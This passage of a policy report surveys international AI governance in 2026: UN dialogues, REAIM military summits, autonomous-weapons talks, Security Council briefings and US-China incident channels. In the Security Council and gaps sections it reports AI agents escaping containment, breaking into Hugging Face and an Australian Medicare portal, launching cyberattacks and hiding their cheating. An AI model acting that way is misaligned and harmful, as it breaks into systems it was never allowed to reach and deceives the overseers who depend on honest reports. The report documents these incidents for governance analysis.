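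Governments can reach agreement more quickly in smaller groups of like-minded countries. Tanner and colleagues describe several from the same summer. In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies in Évian, France, but the leaders' firmest AI commitments concerned children. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington in favour of AI-led growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project that no Western country has joined. None of these groups can speak for both the United States and China, where companies build almost all the leading models.

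Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution requires them, unlike their predecessors, to hold talks between governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The talks are the next obvious opportunity to include loss of control in a text negotiated by governments at the UN.

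Governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue at that review, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The resolution specifies a place and an occasion for only the first two Dialogues. The Panel's members have three-year terms, so they could still be writing annual reports after the Dialogue, which is supposed to discuss those reports, has ended.

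## Military forums between states: responsible-use summits and weapons talks

Delegates cannot discuss war at the UN's AI Dialogue, so governments discuss military AI elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments endorse voluntary principles. In New York, the General Assembly's First Committee votes on resolutions about disarmament and international security, some of which now concern AI. In Geneva, an expert group works on possible rules for autonomous weapons, but any one country can block an agreement.

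### How a REAIM summit works

Like the civilian AI summits, REAIM depends on countries volunteering to host. The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

The host's foreign and defence ministries lead the work together. This makes sense because diplomats can negotiate a principle about testing AI systems, but the defence ministry buys the systems and would have to test them.

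The hosts get much of their expert help from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR (2026) says it has advised all three host governments since well before 2023. It also designed and ran regional consultations in 2025 so that governments and experts outside Europe and East Asia could comment before the Spanish summit. Kenya hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025. UNIDIR's summary of the 2025 round covers procurement, incident response, crisis management and risk reduction. Its director told the summit that REAIM had been instrumental in building global momentum, but UNIDIR helped organise the process, so it is not an independent judge.

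Companies also take part. In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI, after a closed meeting with industry under the Chatham House Rule. UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as collaborators. OpenAI and Google, which both work with the Pentagon, are not on that list, though they may have attended the closed meeting.

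Academics contribute mainly through the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts that published its final report in September 2025. Governments were free to ignore the report, and in A Coruña they left out most of its main recommendations.

### Three documents and who endorsed them

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
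| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by early July 2026 | No | No |

None of the three documents is legally binding. The Call to Action mostly set out concerns, including that armed forces could lose an advantage by adopting AI too late or do harm by adopting it too early. The Blueprint covered principles in more detail and stressed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

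The Pathways document has 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Governments affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for the people who operate the systems. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to share.

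RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, compares the summit's 2026 text with the Global Commission's report. Governments took up the commission's three guiding principles, on international law, structured testing and support for informed decisions, but only two of its five core recommendations. They left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries build knowledge. The RSIS analysts find no mention of human control over nuclear decisions, so the 2026 text is weaker on this subject than the one from Seoul.

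When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 attending states had endorsed the document. That number rose to 40 by 26 February and 45 by early July, according to the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*. Early reports therefore slightly exaggerated the fall in support, though even 45 is well below the total for Seoul.

About two-thirds of the endorsing states are European. Only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal), despite two years of consultations on the continent. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only endorsers with nuclear weapons. Ukraine and Finland endorsed the document, but Poland and the three Baltic states did not, so closeness to Russia does not predict a country's decision.

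### Why the United States and China stayed out

Neither Dawn nor RSIS reports an official explanation from Washington or Beijing. Several people at the summit blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, which made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating technology companies. These tensions explain the hesitation of governments caught between the two sides better than they explain the American decision.

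Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. American actions around that time fit her explanation. The United States signed the vaguer declaration of the civilian summit in New Delhi two weeks later, so it was still willing to endorse a text about AI. Pete Hegseth's January orders to speed up adoption are also in tension with a promise to test more thoroughly.

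Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the wider difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma". Every government might be better off if all of them accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep to them. The comparison fits this document less well, because a government could drop its principles at any time without penalty. A government that signs mainly exposes itself to argument, since domestic critics and allies can quote the principles back at it.

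China had already declined to endorse the Seoul text, so neither the Greenland dispute nor the Spanish wording fully explains its absence. It also did not join the five countries that voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025. It may prefer a forum where every country has an equal vote to a summit series founded by two American allies.

### Whether a fourth document would help

The RSIS analysts Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu doubt that another text would achieve much. Governments already have three such texts and remain free to adopt AI in whatever way promises a military advantage. Harjani and Liu think a fourth summit should focus on practical ways to put limits into effect. They are not sure there will be one, since the Spanish meeting ended without naming a host or a date.

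They are probably right about the text, because the countries that most need persuading have stopped signing. But practical measures are more concrete than principles, so they could meet the same resistance Afina described. Their proposal makes most sense if the summit stops trying to include everyone. The 45 endorsing states could compare testing methods or procurement rules without waiting for the United States or China, although they would be coordinating mainly among themselves.

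Harjani and Liu reject the idea that work at the UN drew support away from REAIM, because REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, also sponsored the UN resolutions. That shows the founders did not intend the two to compete, but a small foreign ministry with one diplomat for the whole subject may well choose the UN, where every country has a vote.

### Votes in the First Committee

All 193 UN members belong to the First Committee, and each has one vote. A draft resolution needs only a majority to pass, and the full Assembly then votes on it again, usually in December. The resolutions are not binding, but no country can veto them, so a government that dislikes a proposal has to vote against it in public.

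The UN General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea led the first resolution, 79/239, and the October draft, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), lists the United States as a sponsor. The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN. The United States, under a new president, voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

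The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American delegation's objection that the 2025 resolution might lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a system of global governance. The resolution itself asked for very little. It arranged a three-day meeting, and UNODA had to write a "factual summary" for the First Committee. The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was the first of its kind under the UN (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The Americans were objecting to what could follow, since such talks do sometimes lead to treaties.

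The Assembly also adopted a Mexican resolution that month on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It demanded that "human control and oversight" remain in place until countries eliminate those weapons. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, though all three had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They probably objected to other countries making demands about their arsenals rather than to human control itself. The nuclear-armed states' dislike of such conditions also helps explain why human control disappeared from the REAIM text two months later.

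In October 2026 the First Committee approved a further resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says those states were calling for negotiations on an instrument, a diplomatic term for any agreed set of rules. The vote came a few weeks before the only meeting that could start such negotiations under the existing weapons convention.

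### The autonomous weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 member countries and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Member countries began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts to continue the work.

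Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons the group is trying to regulate. Once someone activates such a weapon, it uses its sensors and a stored description of a target to choose what to attack, without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A remotely piloted drone is therefore not autonomous in this sense, however advanced it is, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

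The convention's members decide by consensus, which makes the talks slow. But the countries that make the weapons take part, and a rule they accepted would matter more than one adopted over their objections. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* how the discussion spread in 2025 from Geneva to New York, where every UN member could join.

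On 5 September 2026, after years of drafting, the experts agreed on a text containing elements of a possible agreement, but they did not settle whether that agreement would be binding (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Arab News, 2026). In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had urged governments to strengthen the text and use it as a basis for negotiating a new protocol.

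### The November review conference

Governments met in Geneva in the week of 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which could have authorised those negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

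The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The compromise gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

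Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes very different reactions to the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained to reporters that governments had settled for more talk while autonomous weapons were already enabling atrocities.

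Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts can now write the agreement itself, where before they could only formulate elements of one. But the rule that let three countries weaken the outcome in 2026 will still apply in 2028. The new mandate gives those countries no reason to change their minds, and by then they will have two more years of experience with the weapons they don't want to restrict.

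Governments that lose patience could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did a decade later. Both groups got a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Some of the 163 states that voted for the resolution might accept a treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries. The 98 that openly back binding rules are a better guide to how many would, since it is easy to vote for a non-binding resolution.

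### Whether the texts cover future systems

None of these forums has made AGI a subject of its own. Several of their texts could still apply to it, because governments wrote them broadly.

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) has the broadest wording. It affirms that international law applies throughout "the life cycle of artificial intelligence capabilities as well as the systems they enable". A superintelligent planning system would be an AI capability, so the resolution would cover it as soon as an armed force began developing it. But the resolution covers a program that schedules lorry repairs in the same way, so it doesn't help anyone decide what extra care the more capable system needs.

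The mandate for the June 2026 meeting let governments discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps". That wording was broad enough that a delegate could have proposed rules for general-purpose models. The disarmament office's examples of military AI are much more familiar, and include tools that support military decisions, operations against pirates and border security.

The UN also deliberately separates autonomous weapons from other military uses of AI. When the secretary-general asked governments for their views on military AI, he wanted them to focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", as UNIDIR records, because experts in Geneva already dealt with those. In practice the two subjects overlap. An AI system that recommends targets to an officer who approves nearly every one differs only slightly from a weapon that chooses its own targets, but the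 UN discusses the first in New York and the second in Geneva.

The nuclear resolution may be the most useful of all for more capable systems. It calls for human control over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", and applies however advanced the AI is. Governments could therefore object to a system's use in a launch decision without first agreeing that it was AGI.

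The REAIM principles concern AI that an armed force has chosen to use, and they assume a chain of command, trained operators and a tested system. RSIS's detailed review of the latest document describes nothing in it about AGI or systems that resist their operators. UNIDIR (2025) credits the summits with extending the debate beyond autonomous weapons to the many other military uses of AI. This is a real gain in breadth, but it covers today's uses rather than future systems.

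The experts at the Geneva talks could reach a perfect agreement on autonomous weapons and still leave most of Jim Mitre's five problems unaddressed. Those problems include a crippling cyberattack, a model that teaches terrorists to make a pathogen, and a model that escapes human control, none of which looks much like a lethal weapon that selects its own targets.

### Why diplomats keep the subject narrow

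Diplomats defend this narrow focus by saying they can negotiate rules only for things they can define. A government that accepts a ban has to know which of its weapons the ban covers, and its rivals have to be able to tell when it is cheating. Unlike mines, AGI cannot yet be identified clearly enough for either purpose.

The convention's history supports them. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet made much use of these weapons, but everyone understood what they would do. So governments can agree on rules for a technology before it spreads, if they can describe it. Similarly, delegates were able to negotiate over autonomous weapons once they stopped arguing about how intelligent the weapons are and concentrated on what they do without human help.

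This is a good argument for keeping AGI out of the Geneva talks, where any of 128 governments could use a vague word as an excuse to refuse, but a much weaker one for keeping it out of the other two forums. The General Assembly adopted its resolutions without setting a capability threshold for AI systems, and a REAIM host can organise a session on AGI without a legal definition. The British government put loss of control on the programme at Bletchley Park without first defining AGI. If the next host leaves the subject out, the more likely reasons are lack of time or interest, or fear of losing more signatures.

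A narrow agreement on autonomous weapons could still restrict one important use of advanced AI. The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Developers cannot reliably predict how their most capable general-purpose models will behave, so the ban might cover a weapon that relied on such a model to choose targets but allow a simpler one. Most governments would first have to hire people who could test whether a weapon's effects are predictable.

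## Where civilian and military questions meet: the Security Council, US-China talks and unofficial dialogues

The UN Security Council can discuss an escaped commercial AI model and an autonomous weapon at the same meeting, because the UN Charter makes it responsible for international peace and security, which covers both civilian and military technology. The American and Chinese governments can also discuss both, since they need only each other's consent. Scientists and former officials from rival countries meet unofficially and can raise questions that their governments are not ready to discuss.

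### How AI gets onto the Council's agenda

The presidency of the Security Council rotates among its members every month. Most presidents hold at least one meeting on a subject of their choice. The president circulates a note with questions for the members, sets the format and proposes the people who will brief them. A member who objects can force a procedural vote, which needs nine of the 15 votes and can't be vetoed by a permanent member. The United States therefore can't keep AI off the agenda by itself, although it can block any resolution.

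Council presidents have held the AI meetings under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough that members can discuss AI without first agreeing that it threatens peace. But the Council doesn't have to return to the subject. Each member's turn as president comes only about every 15 months, and the next president may prefer another subject, such as water or piracy.

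| Date | Convener and chair | Outside briefers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain; James Cleverly, foreign secretary | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI's opportunities and risks for peace and security |
| 19 December 2024 | United States; Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University | AI and peace and security in general |
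| 24 September 2025 | South Korea; President Lee Jae Myung | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford | AI and peace and security, in a debate open to other UN members |
| 23 September 2026 | France; Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI |

Briefers talked about future systems from the start. In 2023 Zeng warned that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In 2024 LeCun said he expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, probably within the next decade or two. Council members often raised more immediate concerns. According to Arab News, China said in 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

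According to the research group Security Council Report, the 2026 meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cites this assessment and connects the meeting with that summer's incidents. France had invited the head of OpenAI and a founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July.

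### What the briefers asked for

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, was to speak first, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). He described agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. Stanciuc reports that he called for frontier AI to be licensed, so that developers would need official permission.

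Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, telling the ambassadors that "the race is not a law of nature". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, unexpectedly took a similar view. In Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report from Hong Kong, Bessent blames OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and says that AI laboratories could slow their research at any time. But he wanted the companies to take responsibility themselves, while Bengio wanted governments to license them.

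Amodei made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News (2026), a Turkish newspaper, lists them:

- an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- shared standards for model tests
- better evaluation and verification
- a way for countries to report serious safety incidents to each other

Much of the law needed for the first already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited its member states from developing such weapons since 1975, whatever tools they use. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain them. Neither provides inspectors who could check what users can learn from a model, so Amodei's requests about testing and verification would probably change more than another ban would.

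Altman was less specific. He said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to the public should shape them. He also proposed that AI should remain under human control, bring people tangible benefits and increase what individuals can do, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *ورود هوش مصنوعی به دستور کار شورای امنیت سازمان ملل* (2026). Few governments would object to any of this, but diplomats would have trouble acting on such general proposals.

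According to Mehr News, Delangue told the Council that his company was attacked with AI and used AI to defend itself. The report does not mention him asking for a particular rule, but his example is relevant to Bengio's proposal, because a licensing system that kept capable models away from attackers might also keep them from some defenders.

### How governments answered

The United States opposed a global regulatory body. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices. The Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports that he argued nobody can effectively regulate a technology that people do not yet fully understand. He had said much the same at the 2025 meeting. The day before the 2026 meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that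 he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Kratsios is right that governments can write bad rules when they don't understand what they are regulating. But his argument is weaker against incident reporting than against detailed technical rules, because reporting is one way for governments to gain that understanding. His advice to build national expertise is sound, since officials in crisis exercises often found they had none to call on.

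China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Barrot called for an international framework. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, has no veto, but it works by consensus, and the United States is a member.

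The Council does not appear to have adopted a text. Accounts of the meeting mention neither a resolution nor a presidential statement, a weaker text that the Council's president issues when all 15 members agree to it. Given the American position, any text that members accepted would probably have been about sharing best practices.

The Council can move quickly when its permanent members agree. It unanimously adopted resolution 1540 within months of the exposure of a network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. It can also meet within hours in an emergency, and if that emergency involves AI, ambassadors who have already heard Bengio and Amodei will have a little less to learn.

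### Washington and Beijing before 2026

Two leaders can agree on a one-sentence statement much faster than the 15 governments on the UN Security Council or the 193 in the General Assembly can negotiate a general ban on AI weapons, which might take years. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

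On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the new development was China's agreement. The commitment is narrow because it allows AI to analyse warnings of an attack or advise the leader who decides. Neither government can check that the other is complying. The commitment still went further than either government would accept at the UN a year later, when no nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's resolution on the same subject.

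Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials argue the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

### One dialogue with two names

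The new talks began within the trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry calling a September session the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

This arrangement has practical advantages, since trade officials already meet regularly and Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about runaway AI agents. Bessent's department also helps set the restrictions that China resents. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a November rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

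Trump and Xi endorsed the talks during Xi's visit to Washington later in September, and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, calls the talks by their American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News reported that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

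The Chinese government kept the older term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a "dialogue on artificial intelligence", and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calling it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Guo also said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, a role the United States had just rejected in New York.

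The American name refers to AI in general. Bessent expected the talks to cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, all of which are possible concerns with current models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech on 10 November in which he said he also hoped the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, a subject that matters for later models.

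### What the incident channel would have to do

The leaders left out most of the details the channel would need to work. According to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Seven weeks later, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

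In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes the steps still needed. Each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot share incidents it does not know about. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably some technical staff. Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent accessing websites or other systems in either country without permission.

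Experts differ about that threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That focus would keep the number of calls manageable but exclude cases where an agent has entered a power company's network and done nothing yet. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and wants the leaders to hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

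Someone answering a call may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other that an agent's intrusion was not deliberate. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency faced this problem and asked for a back channel to Beijing. Sending technical records would make a call more convincing, but the records might reveal how a company's model works or how an intelligence agency discovered the intrusion. Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

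Australia's experience suggests that even a basic channel would be useful. According to 444, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and the company told the government months later in a message to a general email address. Australia is an American ally, and the Chinese government might draw much worse conclusions from a similar delay.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation should be launched without a human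 being involved".

These are three different rules. The first would stop a drone from choosing its own target. The last would let a general order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Soldiers would need to know which rule applied and what counts as major, but Bessent explained neither.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi asked both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is broader than what Bessent described and does not specifically mention armed forces. The 2024 nuclear statement is better evidence of a shared position because each government published it. A spoken understanding may still be useful if officials write it down later,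 and the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The White House had promised another exchange by November, and the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. UDN reported that officials would hold the next round of their dialogue on 27 November. Bessent, who had announced the American preparations, had led the September round with He, but public reports do not establish whether the November session took place or who led it.

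Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to concede much. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty is coming, but a weaker one to doubt the incident channel, since a country can tell its rival about an escaped agent without slowing its own research.

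### What unofficial dialogues can do

Unofficial talks are a good place to test language on subjects where officials are afraid of conceding too much. An official who proposes wording to another government is in effect making an offer, whereas a retired general or a professor can propose the same wording, find out why the other side dislikes it and try something else.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Bengio and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the dialogues with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, participants called on governments to register the most capable systems. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human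 approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers.

Participants have also compared technical evidence. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. A Chinese official might dismiss that warning from an American agency, but it is harder to dismiss from Yao, who works in China and won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

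After their Geneva session in May 2024, the US and Chinese governments did not hold a second dedicated round of talks on AI until September 2026. The scientists met twice in those 28 months, in Venice and in Shanghai. In Venice, two years before Trump and Xi agreed on their channel, they concentrated on emergency preparedness, including agreements and institutions for dealing with AI incidents across borders.

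The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue more focused on military questions since October 2019. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, initially led it. They wrote about the talks in *Noema* magazine in 2020 and discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how far humans should supervise them. The participants have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which could prevent misunderstandings over phrases like *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

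Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. In unofficial dialogues, retired American and Chinese officers could work through those scenarios without revealing real war plans, then tell their governments where they disagreed.

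### Whether official texts changed

The best evidence of influence is similar wording. In March 2024 the scientists in Beijing said that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In May, ministers at the Seoul summit described the danger of systems that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission". The wording is close enough to suggest a connection, and Bengio was leading the scientific report governments had commissioned for the same summit.

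However, researchers and companies were already testing whether models could replicate themselves, so ministers could have taken the idea from that work. China also did not endorse the Seoul text, so any influence the scientists had on it was on governments that already agreed with them.

The link between the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the nuclear statement of 2024 is weaker. Participants had spent years discussing human control of military AI, and some knew the officials in charge of policy. But the American government had already adopted its position in 2022 and had an obvious reason to ask China to match it. The published statements from Lima do not include a source for the nuclear statement.

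Secrecy makes these questions hard to settle. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva the year before, with the knowledge of the White House and Chinese officials. The meetings had gone unreported for months. Participants would probably say much less if officials had to acknowledge their influence. As a reasonable compromise, organisers could publish the attendance list, the funders and the proposals, and keep only the conversation private. Researchers could then at least compare the proposals with later official texts.

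### Who gets to speak

Critics can fairly call these groups unrepresentative. Most participants in the scientists' dialogues already consider advanced AI dangerous, and few come from countries without leading AI companies. Chinese participants often work at state institutions and may be less free than retired American officials to contradict their government. The organisers can reply that they want to reduce the danger from advanced AI, and that the systems most likely to cause it come mainly from the United States and China. That justifies a small meeting about American and Chinese models, but it does not entitle the participants to speak for humanity, as their statements sometimes seem to do.

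The objection is stronger for the Security Council, where three of the four briefers in 2026 represented AI companies. Briefing the Council makes a chief executive look like a statesman. The day after the briefing, Altman joined Trump and Xi at a White House dinner with other technology executives. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence of misbehaviour.

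France had good reason to invite the companies, since they know more about their models than any foreign ministry does. It also put Bengio, their critic, first on the list. He told the Council that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. Amodei and Altman have now asked on the record for international cooperation, so any government can quote them if their companies later oppose it.

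A Council briefing puts little pressure on an executive, because members mostly read prepared statements and rarely question a briefer at length. By contrast, Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing a week later. A future Council president could ask the companies for written answers to members' questions before the meeting, and publish those answers with the record.

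## Gaps between the forums

By the day after Altman addressed the Security Council, the Australian government had ordered an urgent review and announced that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a Medicare website in June, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). Australia has no seat on the Council, and no intergovernmental AI forum had a procedure for receiving a report of the break-in. People inside a forum can easily miss such a gap, because every forum can fulfil its mandate while none is responsible for the problem.

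### What mapping studies count

Academics have mapped AI governance for several years, and their results depend heavily on what they count. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier attempts. Schmitt (2022) separated initiatives within existing institutions from those created for AI, and looked at whether states or others led them. Tallberg and colleagues (2023) coded, among other things, whether an initiative dealt with military security. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023) collected 200 sets of guidelines and found that governments and companies had written far more of them than international organisations had. Published guidelines are much easier to find and count than closed meetings, so researchers can learn little from this kind of map about what officials discuss.

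*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a more detailed method. Its codebook gives each law or policy its own row and links it to the body that issued or runs it. Coders record whether that body exists only for AI, whether it covers one sector or all of them, and whether it has formal enforcement powers. They count those powers even if the body has never used them on AI, so a country can look better protected than it is. They record the sponsoring department instead of the national legislature, so a hearing like Hawley's would not be recorded. They also note which term each text uses, such as "generative AI" or "frontier AI". AGI and superintelligence are not listed and would have to be coded as "other".

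Many of these scholars call the whole collection a regime complex, meaning a loose set of institutions with overlapping rules on one subject. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places China's new organisation in such a complex. The idea describes overlap well, but finding a gap requires taking a particular problem and asking which institution would deal with it.

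### Scope

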